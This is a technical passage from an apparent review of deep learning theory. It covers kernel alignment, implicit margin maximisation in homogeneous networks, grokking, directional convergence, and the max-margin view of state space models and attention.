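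After silent alignment, |a|² grows along this curve with a single mode. Alignment thus explains how a network with small random weights can reach the special starting point that Saxe and colleagues assumed. They had already found that the curve roughly fitted linear networks with random starts, and warned that its similar fit to nonlinear networks probably depended on the problem.

For all the alignment to be silent, the weakest mode must align before the strongest one is learned. Atanasov and colleagues express this for two layers as

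1/s_min ≪ (1/s_max) log(s_max/σ²).

If the strengths are 4 and 1, σ must be about 4 × 10^(−9) for the right-hand side to be ten times the left. In experiments with ten-output networks trained on whitened digits, the two-layer network behaved much as it does with one output. In deeper networks, the modes were learned at widely separated times, and alignment no longer clearly preceded the fall in loss.

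Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026) analysed the two-layer case more rigorously in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*. They considered whitened data and let the numbers of inputs, hidden units and outputs grow in proportion, so that the number of modes grows too. One layer starts at zero and the other at √(2ρ) times a random matrix with orthonormal columns. As ρ goes to zero, the singular vectors of the network's overall matrix align with those of the target within a fixed time, while the loss stays at its initial value. By a much later time t, the network has learned the singular values above log(1/ρ)/(2t), as far as its rank allows. For ρ = 10^(−8), this threshold is 1.8 at time 5 and 0.9 at time 10. With so many modes, the separate steps in the loss merge into a smooth decline. They studied how the network fits its training data, but not how it generalises.

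Each output also has a tangent kernel of its own. For output c of a two-layer linear network, with second-layer weights a_c, it is

K_c(x, x') = x^T W^T W x' + |a_c|² x·x'.

The first term is the same for every output, and the second depends on c only through the length of a_c. If these lengths are equal, all the outputs have the same kernel, which aligns with all the targets together. Shan and Bordelon extended this argument to any depth, assuming that the targets are similar enough to make the corresponding lengths equal in every layer. A four-layer linear network with ten random targets behaved as they predicted, and no output's kernel aligned more closely with its own target than with the others. In a nonlinear network, the outputs' kernels can differ in more ways, because different inputs can activate different hidden units.

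### How alignment speeds up training

Alignment is useful for training because errors along a leading eigenvector of the kernel matrix shrink fastest. Shan and Bordelon made this precise with a model they call optimal feature evolution. It contains no network, only a matrix Ψ with one column of features for each training example. The kernel matrix is Ψ^TΨ. The errors Δ = f − y follow gradient flow with this kernel, while the features themselves move in the direction that most reduces the loss after the next step:

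dΔ/dt = −Ψ^TΨΔ and dΨ/dt = γΨΔΔ^T.

The number γ sets how fast the features change, and γ = 0 gives lazy training. Differentiating shows that Ψ^TΨ + γΔΔ^T stays constant. If the output starts at zero, this constant is K_0 + γyy^T, where K_0 is the initial kernel matrix. The errors vanish at the end, so

K_∞ = K_0 + γyy^T.

The final kernel of a linear network has the same form. On the training set it is proportional to K_0 + (L − 1)yy^T/s², where K_0 is now the matrix of products x_i·x_j. Shan and Bordelon count only hidden layers, so their L is L − 1 here. Depth has the same role as γ, and each extra layer adds the same amount of label structure.

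The two-point example that introduced kernel alignment shows the gain in speed. The labels were (1, −1), and K_0 had ones on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere, so A was 0.32. With γ = 1, the final kernel has 2 on the diagonal and −0.5 elsewhere, and A is 0.86. The errors shrink to 1% of their initial size in 2.2 units of time, compared with 9.2 for the fixed kernel K_0. Part of this gain comes from the kernel's growth, but its change of shape also matters, because a fixed kernel proportional to K_0 with the same Frobenius norm as the final one still needs 5.0 units. Shan and Bordelon found the same in a ReLU network. They could not reproduce its speed by enlarging its initial kernel.

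These comparisons are with a kernel that keeps its initial shape, so they do not imply that deeper networks train faster. A deeper linear network ends with a better aligned kernel, but if it starts from small weights, it also spends longer on the plateau. In the model, the features can change freely to reduce the loss, whereas a network can change them only through its weights. Shan and Bordelon therefore use the link between γ and depth as a heuristic.

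### Larger learning rates

Under gradient flow from a small initialization, the final kernel of a linear network depends only on the network's depth and target. With finite steps, it also depends on the learning rate. In *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025) trained a two-layer linear network with 400 inputs on 200 examples. The data were close to whitened apart from three stronger directions. For each learning rate, they started training from the same weights and stopped at the same loss. Larger learning rates gave higher alignment A.

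The effect arises at the edge of stability, the oscillating regime in which the sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss, is about 2/η for step size η. In their analysis, W has rank one and sends each training example to a single hidden value. If v is the vector of these values, the outputs are |a|v and the kernel matrix is

K = |a|² X^T X + vv^T,

where the columns of X are the inputs. When the network fits the labels, |a|v = y, so the second term is proportional to yy^T. The ratio |v|²/|a|² then measures how much label structure the kernel contains.

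Sharpness is approximately λ|a|²/n, where n is the number of examples and λ is the largest eigenvalue of X^T X. A larger step size η therefore requires a smaller |a|². To keep the outputs at y, |v| must then grow, and the ratio becomes |y|²/|a|⁴. When stability limits |a|², doubling η halves |a|² and quadruples the ratio.

This exchange cannot happen under gradient flow, because balance between the layers fixes |a|² at s. Finite steps tended to restore balance in the two-weight network, but here they can upset it. The oscillating error lies along the strongest direction of the data, which is nearly perpendicular to β, so it lengthens the first layer more than the second. Jiang and colleagues proved that once the oscillation is large enough, |a|² decreases and |v|² increases while the sharpness is above 2/η and falling. If the loss is no higher at the end of the whole period of falling sharpness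 than at its beginning, the ratio is higher at the end. The increase comes from terms in η², which gradient flow leaves out. Both results assume the rank-one structure and a single unstable direction.

They observed the same pattern in two nonlinear networks, a four-layer network with the GeLU activation (a smooth relative of ReLU) and a small vision transformer (which processes an image as a sequence of patches). They trained both by full-batch gradient descent on squared loss to separate two classes of CIFAR-10 images, using about 2,000 images. In the GeLU network, A rose by 0.003 to 0.007 per step whenever the sharpness was falling, and changed by between −0.0014 and +0.0003 per step while the sharpness was rising. In the transformer, A rose during each fall in sharpness and then lost part of the gain, for a net rise of 0.011 over about 300 steps.

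Timing alone does not show that the fall in sharpness causes the alignment, so Jiang and colleagues also intervened. They used the central flow, a differential equation that follows the average path of oscillating gradient descent. It is gradient flow plus a sharpness penalty that depends on the learning rate. In the GeLU network, the central flow reproduced the higher alignment at larger learning rates. When they removed the penalty partway through training and continued with plain gradient flow, A was lower than when they kept it.

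## How are margin maximisation and kernel alignment connected?

The standard derivation of kernel alignment uses squared loss and concerns early training, while the margin results use exponential-type losses and concern late training.

Both results nevertheless involve the gradients ∇f(x), which are the features of the tangent kernel and also appear in the KKT conditions of the margin problem. A homogeneous network at a KKT point is therefore a support vector machine whose kernel is the network's final tangent kernel.

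### A support vector machine in the final kernel

With the labels written out again, the margin problem in parameter space is to minimise ½|θ|² subject to y_i f(x_i) ≥ 1. At a KKT point,

θ = Σ_i λ_i y_i ∇f(x_i),

where the coefficients λ_i are non-negative, and zero for every example that is not a support vector. Homogeneity supplies a second equation. Differentiating f(cθ; x) = c^L f(θ; x) with respect to c and then setting c = 1 gives

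θ·∇f(x) = L f(x).

Taking the inner product of the first equation with ∇f(x) and substituting the second gives

f(x) = (1/L) Σ_i λ_i y_i K(x, x_i).

Lyu and Li (2019) proved in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* that θ also has the direction of the hard-margin solution for this kernel. With the features ∇f(x) fixed at their final values, that solution is the shortest vector w with y_i w·∇f(x_i) ≥ 1. The vector w = θ/L meets these constraints because y_i θ·∇f(x_i) = L y_i f(x_i) ≥ L. It is also a non-negative combination of the support vectors' features. The problem is convex when the features are fixed, so these conditions make θ/L optimal.

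The starting weights do not appear in the formula, because their share of θ vanishes as θ grows. With squared loss and finite weights they remain part of the solution, which is why the corresponding result for regression relied on silent alignment. Weight decay removes this dependence. If the loss is Σ_i ½(f(x_i) − y_i)² + (λ/2)|θ|², then at any stationary point λθ = Σ_i (y_i − f(x_i)) ∇f(x_i), and the same steps give

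f(x) = k(x)·(K + λL I)^(−1) y.

This is ridge regression with the network's final kernel, whatever path the kernel took during training.

### Deep linear networks

In a fully connected linear network with balanced, rank-one layers, the kernel is a multiple of

x^T[(L − 1)bb^T + I]x', where b = β/|β|.

The formula depends only on the structure of the layers, so it also holds for exponential loss. The matrix in brackets multiplies b by L. Suppose that β = Σ_i α_i y_i x_i is the ordinary support vector machine solution. Using the same coefficients with the aligned kernel gives

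Σ_i α_i y_i x^T[(L − 1)bb^T + I]x_i = x^T[(L − 1)bb^T + I]β = L β·x,

which is the same classifier up to scale. The ordinary maximum-margin direction therefore also solves the support vector problem for the aligned kernel.

A kernel aligned with some other direction fails this test. In the three-point example from the first section, a two-layer network with β along (1, 1) has a kernel aligned with (1, 1), but the support vector machine for that kernel points along (0.5, 1). The network is not at a KKT point, so training keeps turning β, and the kernel turns with it.

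If training starts from small weights, all examples have nearly equal influence at first, and the kernel aligns with Σ_i y_i x_i. In the three-point example this sum is (5, 4), which is 25 degrees from the maximum-margin direction. The kernel turns the remaining 25 degrees as slowly as the margin grows, so only part of the alignment is silent, meaning that it happens before the loss falls appreciably.

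The initial and final kernels lead to the same classifier in fully connected linear networks, but can lead to different ones in diagonal networks. When the two layers of a diagonal network have equal weights, its kernel is 2 Σ_i |β_i| x_i x_i'. For the earlier single example z = (2, 1), the initial kernel is proportional to x·x' and gives the solution (0.4, 0.2). At the l1 solution (0.5, 0), the kernel has become x₁x₁', so a support vector machine with this kernel uses only the first coordinate.

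### Limits of the result

The formula cannot predict the outcome of training, because computing the final kernel requires the trained network. Infinitely wide networks are an exception, since their kernel stays at its initial value. *On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine* (2021) shows that such a network becomes a hard-margin support vector machine with that initial kernel when it is trained on the hinge loss with a vanishing weight penalty.

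A KKT point also may not have the largest margin. Its weights are optimal if the features are held fixed, but changing the weights changes the features. In the diagonal network that did not reach the l1 optimum because it started with u₁ = v₁ = 0, the final kernel is 2x₂x₂', which does not depend on the first coordinate, and the limit β = (0, 1) is the support vector solution for that kernel. For ReLU networks, whose gradient jumps at some weights, Lyu and Li proved the result under gradient flow with a suitable choice of generalised gradient at those points.

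The formula does not imply a high kernel alignment A either. A one-layer model satisfies it with a kernel that never changes. Even if every example is a support vector with the same coefficient λ₁, the formula only gives Ky = (L/λ₁)y, which makes the labels an eigenvector of the kernel matrix. The labels were an eigenvector of both two-point matrices in the first section, and the alignments of those matrices were 0.32 and 0.95. The link between a large margin and a well-aligned kernel depends on how the architecture ties the features to the weights, as the rank-one layers do in a linear network.

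The connection also depends on measuring weights by their Euclidean length. *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Jacobs and Montúfar, 2026) studies training methods that favour other measures of length. It derives a similar support vector problem that ordinary kernel methods cannot, in general, express.

### From the initial kernel to the final one

A homogeneous network that starts from large weights first approaches the maximum-margin solution for its initial kernel, and much later the one for its final kernel. Moroshko and colleagues traced this slow shift from one support vector machine to another in diagonal networks.

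Weight decay at rate λ speeds up this change. In the diagonal network with β_i = u_i² − v_i² and z = (2, 1), the equation for u_i becomes du_i/dt = 2r z_i u_i − λu_i. The earlier formula for β still holds, with αe^(−λt) in place of α, so the network behaves as though its starting scale were shrinking. The table gives approximate values for α = 10 and λ = 0.001.

| Time | αe^(−λt) | β₁/β₂ |
|---|---|---|
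| 1,000 | 3.7 | 2.01 |
| 2,000 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 3,000 | 0.50 | 4.1 |
| 4,000 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 5,000 | 0.07 | 30 |

With weight decay, the loss falls below 0.001 within one unit of time. The direction then stays close to the l2 solution, where the ratio is 2, for about two thousand more units. The ratio passes 7.5 at a time of about 3,600, when the loss is still about 0.0002. Without weight decay, the loss had to fall to about 10^(−5,000) for the ratio to reach 7.5.

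### Grokking with weight decay

A late change of classifier can produce grokking, in which test accuracy rises long after training accuracy has reached 100%. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022, in networks learning modular arithmetic. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) proves that starting weights of large scale α and a small weight decay λ can cause a sharp transition at a time of about (log α)/λ.

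Their theorem applies to smooth homogeneous networks that start with zero output and train by gradient flow, in the limit where the initialisation scale α grows and the weight decay λ shrinks like a power of 1/α. For any constant c between 0 and 1, the network matches the maximum-margin classifier for its initial kernel at time (1 − c)(log α)/λ. By time (1 + c)(log α)/λ, the direction of its weights is close to a KKT point of the full margin problem.

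During the first phase, the weights shrink considerably, but their direction barely changes. Homogeneity multiplies the effect of any change in direction by (αe^(−λt))^L. While this factor is large, a tiny change in direction is enough to fit the data, so the features stay nearly constant. Once αe^(−λt) has fallen to about 1, fitting the data requires a substantial change in direction, and the features change.

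Whether test accuracy rises or falls depends on the data. Lyu and colleagues trained a diagonal network on 256 examples with 100,000 coordinates, only three of which determined the label. Up to constants, the l2 solution needs about 300,000 examples to generalise on this task, and the l1 solution about 100. The network fitted the training set quickly but generalised only after the transition, when test accuracy reached 100%. When they instead trained on 32 examples from two classes with a large l2 margin, test accuracy started at 100% and later dropped to nearly 50%, which they called "misgrokking".

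In a nonlinear test, a two-layer ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units learned to add numbers modulo 97 from 40% of all pairs. Training accuracy reached 100% within a million steps, while test accuracy stayed near chance until about ten million steps and then jumped to 100%. Larger starting weights or smaller weight decay delayed the jump, as the theory predicts, although the theorem does not cover ReLU. Without weight decay, the network still generalised eventually, but test accuracy rose gradually, from about 10^100 to 10^10,000 units of gradient-flow time. Following this rise required dividing the step size by the loss.

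### Grokking with squared loss

Grokking does not require a classification margin or weight decay. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) produced it with plain gradient descent on squared loss. The target was the quadratic function ½(β·x)² of D inputs. The network averaged the outputs of hidden units with activation h + (ε/2)h² and multiplied the average by an output scale α.

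The initial kernel strongly favours linear functions. Its eigenvalue for them is 1/D, while for most quadratic functions it is of order 1/D². The network therefore first fits the training data partly with a linear function, which raises the test loss. Later its weights align with β and the test loss falls. A fixed kernel would need on the order of D² examples to learn the target, but a network that learns features can do so with far fewer.

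Kumar and colleagues identified three conditions for the delay.

- Training starts lazily. Increasing α lengthened the delay, and a small α removed it.
- The initial kernel is poorly aligned with the labels. When they used the kernel's top eigenvector as labels, the network generalised immediately. With the 70th eigenvector it grokked, and with the 100th it never generalised.
- The training set has an intermediate size. In one comparison, 50 examples were too few for the network to generalise, 120 produced grokking, and with 500 the test loss fell along with the training loss.

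Poor initial alignment could even improve the final result, because it forced the network to learn better features. α also controlled the delay in a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition with cross-entropy and AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. At α = 0.5, raising weight decay from 1 to 5 removed grokking, and then raising α to 1.4 restored it.

This is good evidence that slow feature learning can cause grokking, but the transformer does not fit the simplest version of this explanation. Its loss diverged from the linearised model's early in training, well before the transformer generalised. Kumar and colleagues concluded that a transition from lazy to rich training is sufficient but not necessary for delayed feature learning.

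### Alignment during grokking

Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, measured kernel alignment directly while fully connected networks and transformers grokked. They used only the last layer's kernel, which compares the final hidden activations of two inputs, and computed its alignment with the labels separately for training and test examples. The tasks were addition modulo 113, composition of permutations of five objects, and finding the parity of three relevant bits among 40.

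In a fully connected network learning permutations, alignment was much higher on the training set than on the test set. The gap peaked around the time training accuracy reached 100%, then shrank towards zero as test accuracy rose. The same broad pattern appeared across tasks and architectures, and the gap was much smaller in comparable networks that did not grok. A network can therefore have high alignment on the training set and still generalise poorly.

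The hidden features were already improving before test accuracy rose. Chou and colleagues measured this by the number of random dimensions needed to keep the classes linearly separable. On training data, 20% to 80% of the total fall in this number came before grokking began, and on test data, 5% to 50% did. This contradicts a strict version of the lazy-to-rich account, in which the features stay frozen until grokking begins, but it is compatible with gradual feature learning that affects test accuracy only late. The last-layer kernel is only one part of the full tangent kernel, so these measurements do not show how far the whole network was from lazy training.

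Chou and colleagues also questioned a well-known example of grokking on MNIST, which Kumar and colleagues had used to test their account. The effect requires starting weights more than four times the usual size and only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images. Test accuracy ends near 80%, although a support vector machine can reach nearly 98%. The hidden features became worse before the delayed improvement, and both effects disappeared under standard training. The example shows that poor initialisation can delay generalisation, but it is weak evidence about ordinary image classifiers.

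### Other explanations of grokking

Several earlier theories attribute grokking to a falling weight norm, because good solutions either lie within a certain range of norms or need smaller weights than memorising ones. Kumar and colleagues found counterexamples in modular arithmetic and in their quadratic task, where the norm rose as the network generalised. Lyu and colleagues add that the norm alone does not restrict which classifiers a homogeneous network can represent, since rescaling the weights leaves every predicted label unchanged. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still regards the norm's causal role as unclear.

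Noise can also drive the late phase. Lyu and colleagues cite a proof that adding random noise to the labels at each step moves a diagonal network from a poor solution to a sparse one. This takes on the order of 1/η² steps for a small step size η. The noise pushes the network towards solutions where the loss has low curvature, so the move requires neither weight decay nor margin maximisation.

*The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) still calls delayed feature learning the "prominent explanation" for grokking. The more recent *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) challenges this, arguing that the main cause is a mismatch between the weights that fit the training data and those that fit the validation data. On this view, the architecture and dataset determine the mismatch, while starting scale and weight decay only affect the path that training takes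 and cannot produce grokking by themselves if the two sets of weights coincide. This agrees with the effect of dataset size in Kumar and colleagues' experiments and with misgrokking, where different data reversed the outcome. But the mismatch alone does not determine when a network will generalise, for which Lyu and colleagues' theory gives an explicit estimate.

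## Do nonlinear networks also increase their margin?

Homogeneous networks also increase their margin once they have fitted the training set. Lyu and Li proved this in 2019 for networks of any depth and width, including those with ReLU activations. Later results extend to many networks with biases, skip connections or smooth activations, but under stronger assumptions. Nearly all of this theory describes late training by gradient flow or full-batch gradient descent. The next section covers whether the margin reaches its largest possible value.

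### A smoothed margin

Let q_i = y_i f(x_i) be the margin of example i before normalisation, and let R = Σ_i exp(−q_i) be the total loss over n examples. The normalised margin, the smallest q_i divided by |θ|^L, can fall briefly during training. Suppose that one example has a margin of 10 and a hundred others have margins of 10.1. Together the hundred have about 90 times as much weight in the gradient as the first one, so an update that helps them may reduce the smallest margin. Lyu and Li therefore followed a smoothed version,

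γ = log(1/R)/|θ|^L.

The largest term in R comes from the example with the smallest margin, and there are n terms, so log(1/R) is at most log n below the smallest margin. For 60,000 training images, log n is 11, so the smallest margin is between 23 and 34 at a total loss of 10^(−10), and between 2,031 and 2,042 at 10^(−882). The difference between γ and the true normalised margin approaches zero as the loss falls.

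The theorem assumes gradient flow on a homogeneous network and requires R to drop below 1 at some point. Every exp(−q_i) is then below 1, so the network classifies every example correctly. From that time on:

- γ never decreases, and it rises whenever the direction θ/|θ| is changing.
- The loss tends to zero and |θ| tends to infinity.
- Every limit direction, meaning a direction that θ approaches arbitrarily closely at arbitrarily late times, is that of a KKT point of the margin problem in parameter space.

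The same result holds for the logistic loss and cross-entropy, with a slightly different γ. The theorem does not restrict the starting weights or explain how the network came to fit the data.

The network f(x) = a max(0, bx) with one example, x = 1 and label +1, is small enough to check by hand. Training starts at a = 1 and b = 0.5, where the loss is 0.61 and γ = ab/(a² + b²) = 0.4. While b is positive, the ReLU has no effect and a² − b² stays at 0.75, as in the linear network with two weights. When b reaches 2, a is 2.18 and γ is 0.498, just below its largest possible value of 0.5.

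### Why it cannot fall

The proof splits the motion of θ into a radial part, which changes its length ρ, and a tangential part, which changes its direction. Let v = dρ/dt be the radial speed and u the tangential speed.

1. Homogeneity gives θ·∇q_i = L q_i, so ρv = L Σ_i exp(−q_i) q_i. Every q_i is at least log(1/R), hence ρv ≥ L R log(1/R). This is positive while R < 1, so the weights grow.
2. Under gradient flow the loss falls at the rate v² + u².
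3. The relative growth rate of log(1/R) is therefore (v² + u²)/(R log(1/R)). By step 1, this is at least L(v² + u²)/(ρv).
4. The relative growth rate of ρ^L is Lv/ρ. Subtracting it leaves

d(log γ)/dt ≥ L u²/(ρv) ≥ 0.

Radial motion thus raises log(1/R) at least as fast as it raises ρ^L, and tangential motion lowers the loss without lengthening θ.

The KKT conditions follow from the same inequality. γ cannot exceed the largest normalised margin, so its total increase is finite, while ρ grows without limit. So there are arbitrarily late times at which the tangential speed is tiny compared with the radial speed. At those times θ is almost parallel to Σ_i exp(−q_i) ∇q_i. The examples with the smallest margins dominate this sum, as they do for a linear classifier, which gives the KKT conditions.

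Lyu and Li also derived that the loss falls like 1/(t (log t)^(2−2/L)), as it does in linear networks, and that the norm of θ grows like (log t)^(1/L). In a four-layer network, the norm grows by only about 19% between t = 1,000 and t = 1,000,000.

They proved the same results for gradient descent with small constant steps, but only for networks whose output is twice continuously differentiable in the weights. This excludes ReLU but allows the activation z² and ReLU raised to a power above 2. Their ReLU result therefore holds only for infinitely small steps.

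### Margins on MNIST and CIFAR-10

To test the prediction, Lyu and Li trained a convolutional ReLU network with four weight layers on MNIST. One version had biases in every layer, and the other had them only in the first, which keeps it homogeneous. They used random batches of 100 images, so the theorem does not strictly cover either version. With a constant learning rate of 0.01, both fitted the training set after about 100 epochs. Their normalised margins then kept rising, but only to about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. (Here the normalisation divides by the product of the layers' norms and ignores biases after the first layer.)

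A second schedule raised the learning rate as the loss fell. For the homogeneous network it gave these results, all at 100% training accuracy:

| Epochs | Training loss | Normalised margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 10^(−10) | 0.000057 | 99.3% |
| 75 | 10^(−15) | 0.000095 | 99.3% |
| 107 | 10^(−20) | 0.00013 | 99.3% |
| 935 | 10^(−120) | 0.00046 | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | 10^(−882) | 0.00118 | 99.1% |

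The margin grew 21-fold while test accuracy fell by 0.2 points. On CIFAR-10, the margin of a modified VGG-16, a deeper convolutional network, also rose after the network had fitted the data, with or without biases, and test accuracy hardly changed.

The larger margin made the MNIST network more robust. If the normalised output changes by at most K per unit of distance in the input, an image with normalised margin m lies at least m/K from the nearest misclassified input. Lyu and Li searched for the smallest change that would fool the network and found that longer training made such changes harder to find, on both training and test images. Most of the gain came before epoch 935. The experiments are good evidence that margins keep growing in practice, but they provide little evidence that this growth explains test accuracy.

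### Does the direction settle?

The theorem does not guarantee that θ/|θ| converges to a single limit. Lyu and Li constructed a model in which it doesn't, based on the "Mexican hat", a known counterexample in optimisation whose surface has a spiral groove.

The model has three weights (x, y, z), and every example has the margin |θ|^L (1 − h), where h depends only on the direction of θ. Since h is zero on the circle z = 0 and positive elsewhere, every direction on that circle has the largest normalised margin. Let r be the distance of θ/|θ| from the z axis. If training starts in the groove, the angle of θ around that axis follows 1/(1 − r²) as r approaches 1. This is about eight full turns at r = 0.99 and 80 at r = 0.999. The margin converges to its maximum, but the direction keeps circling. The model is infinitely differentiable away from zero, so smoothness alone does not guarantee that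 the direction converges.

In their 2020 paper on directional convergence, Ji and Telgarsky found a condition that does. They assume that the network is definable, a notion from logic that excludes endless oscillation. For instance, a definable function of one variable can switch between rising and falling only finitely many times. Polynomials, exponentials, maxima and their combinations are all definable, which covers linear, convolutional, ReLU and max-pooling layers. A sine wave with infinitely many periods, which the spiral groove relies on, is not definable.

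They proved that, under gradient flow from a total loss below the threshold, the path of θ/|θ| has finite length, so θ/|θ| converges. The proof bounds the remaining length of the path by a function of the gap between γ and its limit, and this function goes to zero with the gap. The normalised margin of every training example therefore converges, not just the smallest.

Under a second theorem, the angle between θ and the negative gradient of the loss tends to zero if ∇f changes at a bounded rate near every point in weight space. Squared ReLU meets this condition, but ReLU does not because its slope jumps. Lyu and Li's KKT argument guarantees a small angle only at selected times, whereas this theorem guarantees that the angle stays small. The result does not need definability if the network is twice continuously differentiable. The weights and gradient in the Mexican hat model therefore align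 with each other even though both keep turning.

Ji and Telgarsky tested convergence on CIFAR-10 with a bias-free AlexNet, which is homogeneous, and with standard DenseNet and ResNet, which are not. They used random batches of 512 images, without momentum or weight decay, and divided the step size by the loss. In all three networks, the margins of the training images levelled off. The margins of DenseNet and ResNet have no natural normalisation by the weights, so Ji and Telgarsky divided each margin by the median one. The plots therefore show that the margins settled relative to each other, but not that the smallest one grew relative to the weights.

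Convergence can also happen well after the network has fitted the data. In a two-layer squared-ReLU network with 10,000 hidden units, the decision boundary on a small synthetic dataset kept changing after training accuracy reached 100%. Even at this width, the boundary was not close to the maximum-margin boundary for the initial tangent kernel.

### When parameters scale at different rates

An output bias is enough to break homogeneity. Consider

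f(x) = a max(0, wx + b) + c.

Doubling all four parameters quadruples the first term but only doubles c. Multiplying c by 4 and the other three parameters by 2 does quadruple the output. *The Asymmetric Maximum Margin Bias of Quasi-Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Kunin, Yamamura and colleagues, 2022) calls a network quasi-homogeneous if each parameter has a rate λ_i ≥ 0 such that multiplying every parameter by s^(λ_i) multiplies the output by s. In the example, c has rate 1 and the other parameters have rate 1/2. The definition covers ReLU networks with biases, skip connections and normalisation layers.

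They proved that gradient flow on the exponential loss again leads to a KKT point of a margin problem, but only the parameters with the highest rate count towards the norm. The proof assumes that R falls below 1, that the suitably rescaled weights converge, and that the network cannot separate the data without the highest-rate parameters.

This bias can shrink the distance between the decision boundary and the data. Kunin and colleagues give the example of a linear classifier on three inputs, where the coefficient β₁ is a single weight, β₂ is a product of five weights and β₃ is a product of ten. The two classes fill balls of radius r around the points ±(0.87, 0.43, 0.25). An ordinary linear classifier leaves a gap of 1 − r between its boundary and the balls. In the network with unequal products, only β₁ counts towards the norm, so training relies on the first input as little as it can while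 still separating the classes. Their formula gives a gap of 0.30 instead of 0.40 for r = 0.6, and 0.15 instead of 0.49 for r = 0.51.

Below r = 0.5, the network can separate the balls without β₁, so the theorem no longer applies. In simulations, β₁ then collapsed and the same pattern restarted with β₂. Kunin and colleagues conjecture that, in general, training discards the highest-rate parameters if possible, then minimises the norm of the next group. In the ReLU example with output bias c, this would make c irrelevant whenever the other parameters can fit the data without it.

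Normalisation layers cancel the scale of the weights before them, so those weights have rate 0. In a ResNet-18, only the last layer's weights and biases count in the margin problem. Kunin and colleagues proved that, for a sufficiently expressive network with a normalised last hidden layer, the best solution of this problem is neural collapse. Training is only guaranteed to reach a KKT point, so it may not find that solution.

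### Nearly homogeneous networks

Smooth activations such as GELU fit neither definition, because rescaling the weights does not multiply the output by an exact factor. But GELU approaches ReLU for large inputs, and the weights grow without limit. Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem based on this observation in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*.

A network that is homogeneous of order M satisfies θ·∇f = M f exactly. In a near-homogeneous network the two sides may differ, but the difference can grow at most like |θ|^(M−1), one power more slowly than the output can. (The output and its gradient must also stay within matching polynomial bounds.) For the network a max(0, wx + b) + c,

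θ·∇f = 2a max(0, wx + b) + c = 2f − c.

The error is |c|, which is at most |θ|, so the network is near-homogeneous of order 2. Its homogeneous part is the limit of f(sθ)/s² as s goes to infinity, which is a max(0, wx + b). The output bias disappears, in line with the conjecture of Kunin and colleagues. By the same calculation, a block that adds its unchanged input to the output of a ReLU layer loses that skip connection in the limit.

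The training loss must also fall further than before. In the example, the condition of Cai and colleagues becomes R < exp(−|θ|), which forces every margin to exceed |θ|, the most that the output bias could contribute. For |θ| = 10, the total loss must drop below 0.000045. From then on, the modified margin

(log(1/R) − |θ|)/|θ|²

never decreases under gradient flow. The loss and norm follow the same rates as in a homogeneous network of order 2, and the direction converges. If the network is also continuously differentiable and its gradient is close enough to that of its homogeneous part, the limit is a KKT point of the margin problem for the homogeneous part.

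Cai and colleagues extended these results to full-batch gradient descent with any constant step size η. Their extension applies to twice differentiable networks once the loss has fallen below a level proportional to 1/η. Near-homogeneity holds for VGG networks, and for ResNet and DenseNet without batch normalisation. Softmax and normalisation layers violate it because their outputs are bounded, so the results do not cover the standard DenseNet that Ji and Telgarsky tested.

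It is harder to prove that training reaches the required loss. Cai and colleagues proved this for a two-layer network with skip connections and leaky ReLU (which has a small positive slope for negative inputs), starting from zero on symmetric, linearly separable data. In general, they showed only that weights with the required loss exist whenever the homogeneous part of the network can separate the data, not that gradient descent finds them.

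### Sequences of different lengths

The theorems so far assume that all training examples pass through the same function. Sequence models often apply the same weights more times to some examples than to others. For example, a linear autoregressive model with one weight w predicts each number as w times the previous one, so its output after T steps from a starting value x is w^T x. Suppose two examples both have x = 1 and label +1, but one has T = 1 and the other has T = 3. At w = 5 their margins are 5 and 125, and the second example contributes a negligible share of the gradient.

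*Implicit Bias in State Space Models and Linear Autoregressive Training* (Katzhendler, Yehudai and Vardi, 2026) proves a general version of this effect. A state space model reads a sequence one item x at a time and updates a hidden state h to Ah + Bx, so longer inputs involve higher powers of A. The paper studies linear versions, without the nonlinearities that practical models include, trained by full-batch gradient descent on the exponential loss.

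The important quantity is the effective degree of each example's margin, which is the power of |θ| at which the margin grows during training. It can be lower than the polynomial's degree. For example, if the three weights grow as (t, t, t), the quadratic w₁ + (w₂ − w₃)² equals t, so it grows only linearly.

The final direction is a KKT point of a margin problem in which only the examples with the lowest effective degree must reach a margin of 1. For the other examples, the leading part of the margin only has to be non-negative. Short sequences tend to have lower effective degrees, so they can determine the classifier while longer ones have almost no influence on it. Katzhendler and colleagues call this "length bias".

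The theorem assumes that the loss goes to zero, that the weights converge in direction, and that every margin has a whole-number effective degree. These are assumptions about the outcome of training, as in the early work on linear networks, and some training paths may violate the last assumption. In experiments with one, three and five autoregressive steps, the assumptions appeared to hold, and the examples with the lowest effective degree ended with the margins the theorem predicts.

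The paper also found a case that the theory of near-homogeneous networks does not cover. In one autoregressive problem with a single example, the margin is a polynomial of degree 4, but when training starts from zero, the weights move in a direction where the margin grows only linearly. The loss therefore never becomes small enough, relative to the weights, to meet Cai and colleagues' condition. The effective degree can also depend on the starting weights, so two runs on the same data can favour different margins.

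### Attention as a choice between tokens

A transformer's attention layer takes a weighted average of the input tokens. A softmax computes the weights by exponentiating each token's score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (2023) first connected training such a layer to support vector machines, and *Transformers as Support Vector Machines* (Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues, 2023) extended the connection to self-attention.

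They consider a single layer with input tokens x_t, a query vector z and attention scores x_t·Wz. A fixed linear output layer v turns the averaged token into a prediction, and only W is trained. Each token has a value y v·x_t for the prediction, and the average can never have a higher value than the best token. The loss is therefore lowest when the best token gets all the weight, which a softmax achieves only as W grows infinitely large. The corresponding support vector problem is to minimise the Frobenius norm of W subject to

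(x_best − x_t)·Wz ≥ 1 for every other token t in every input.

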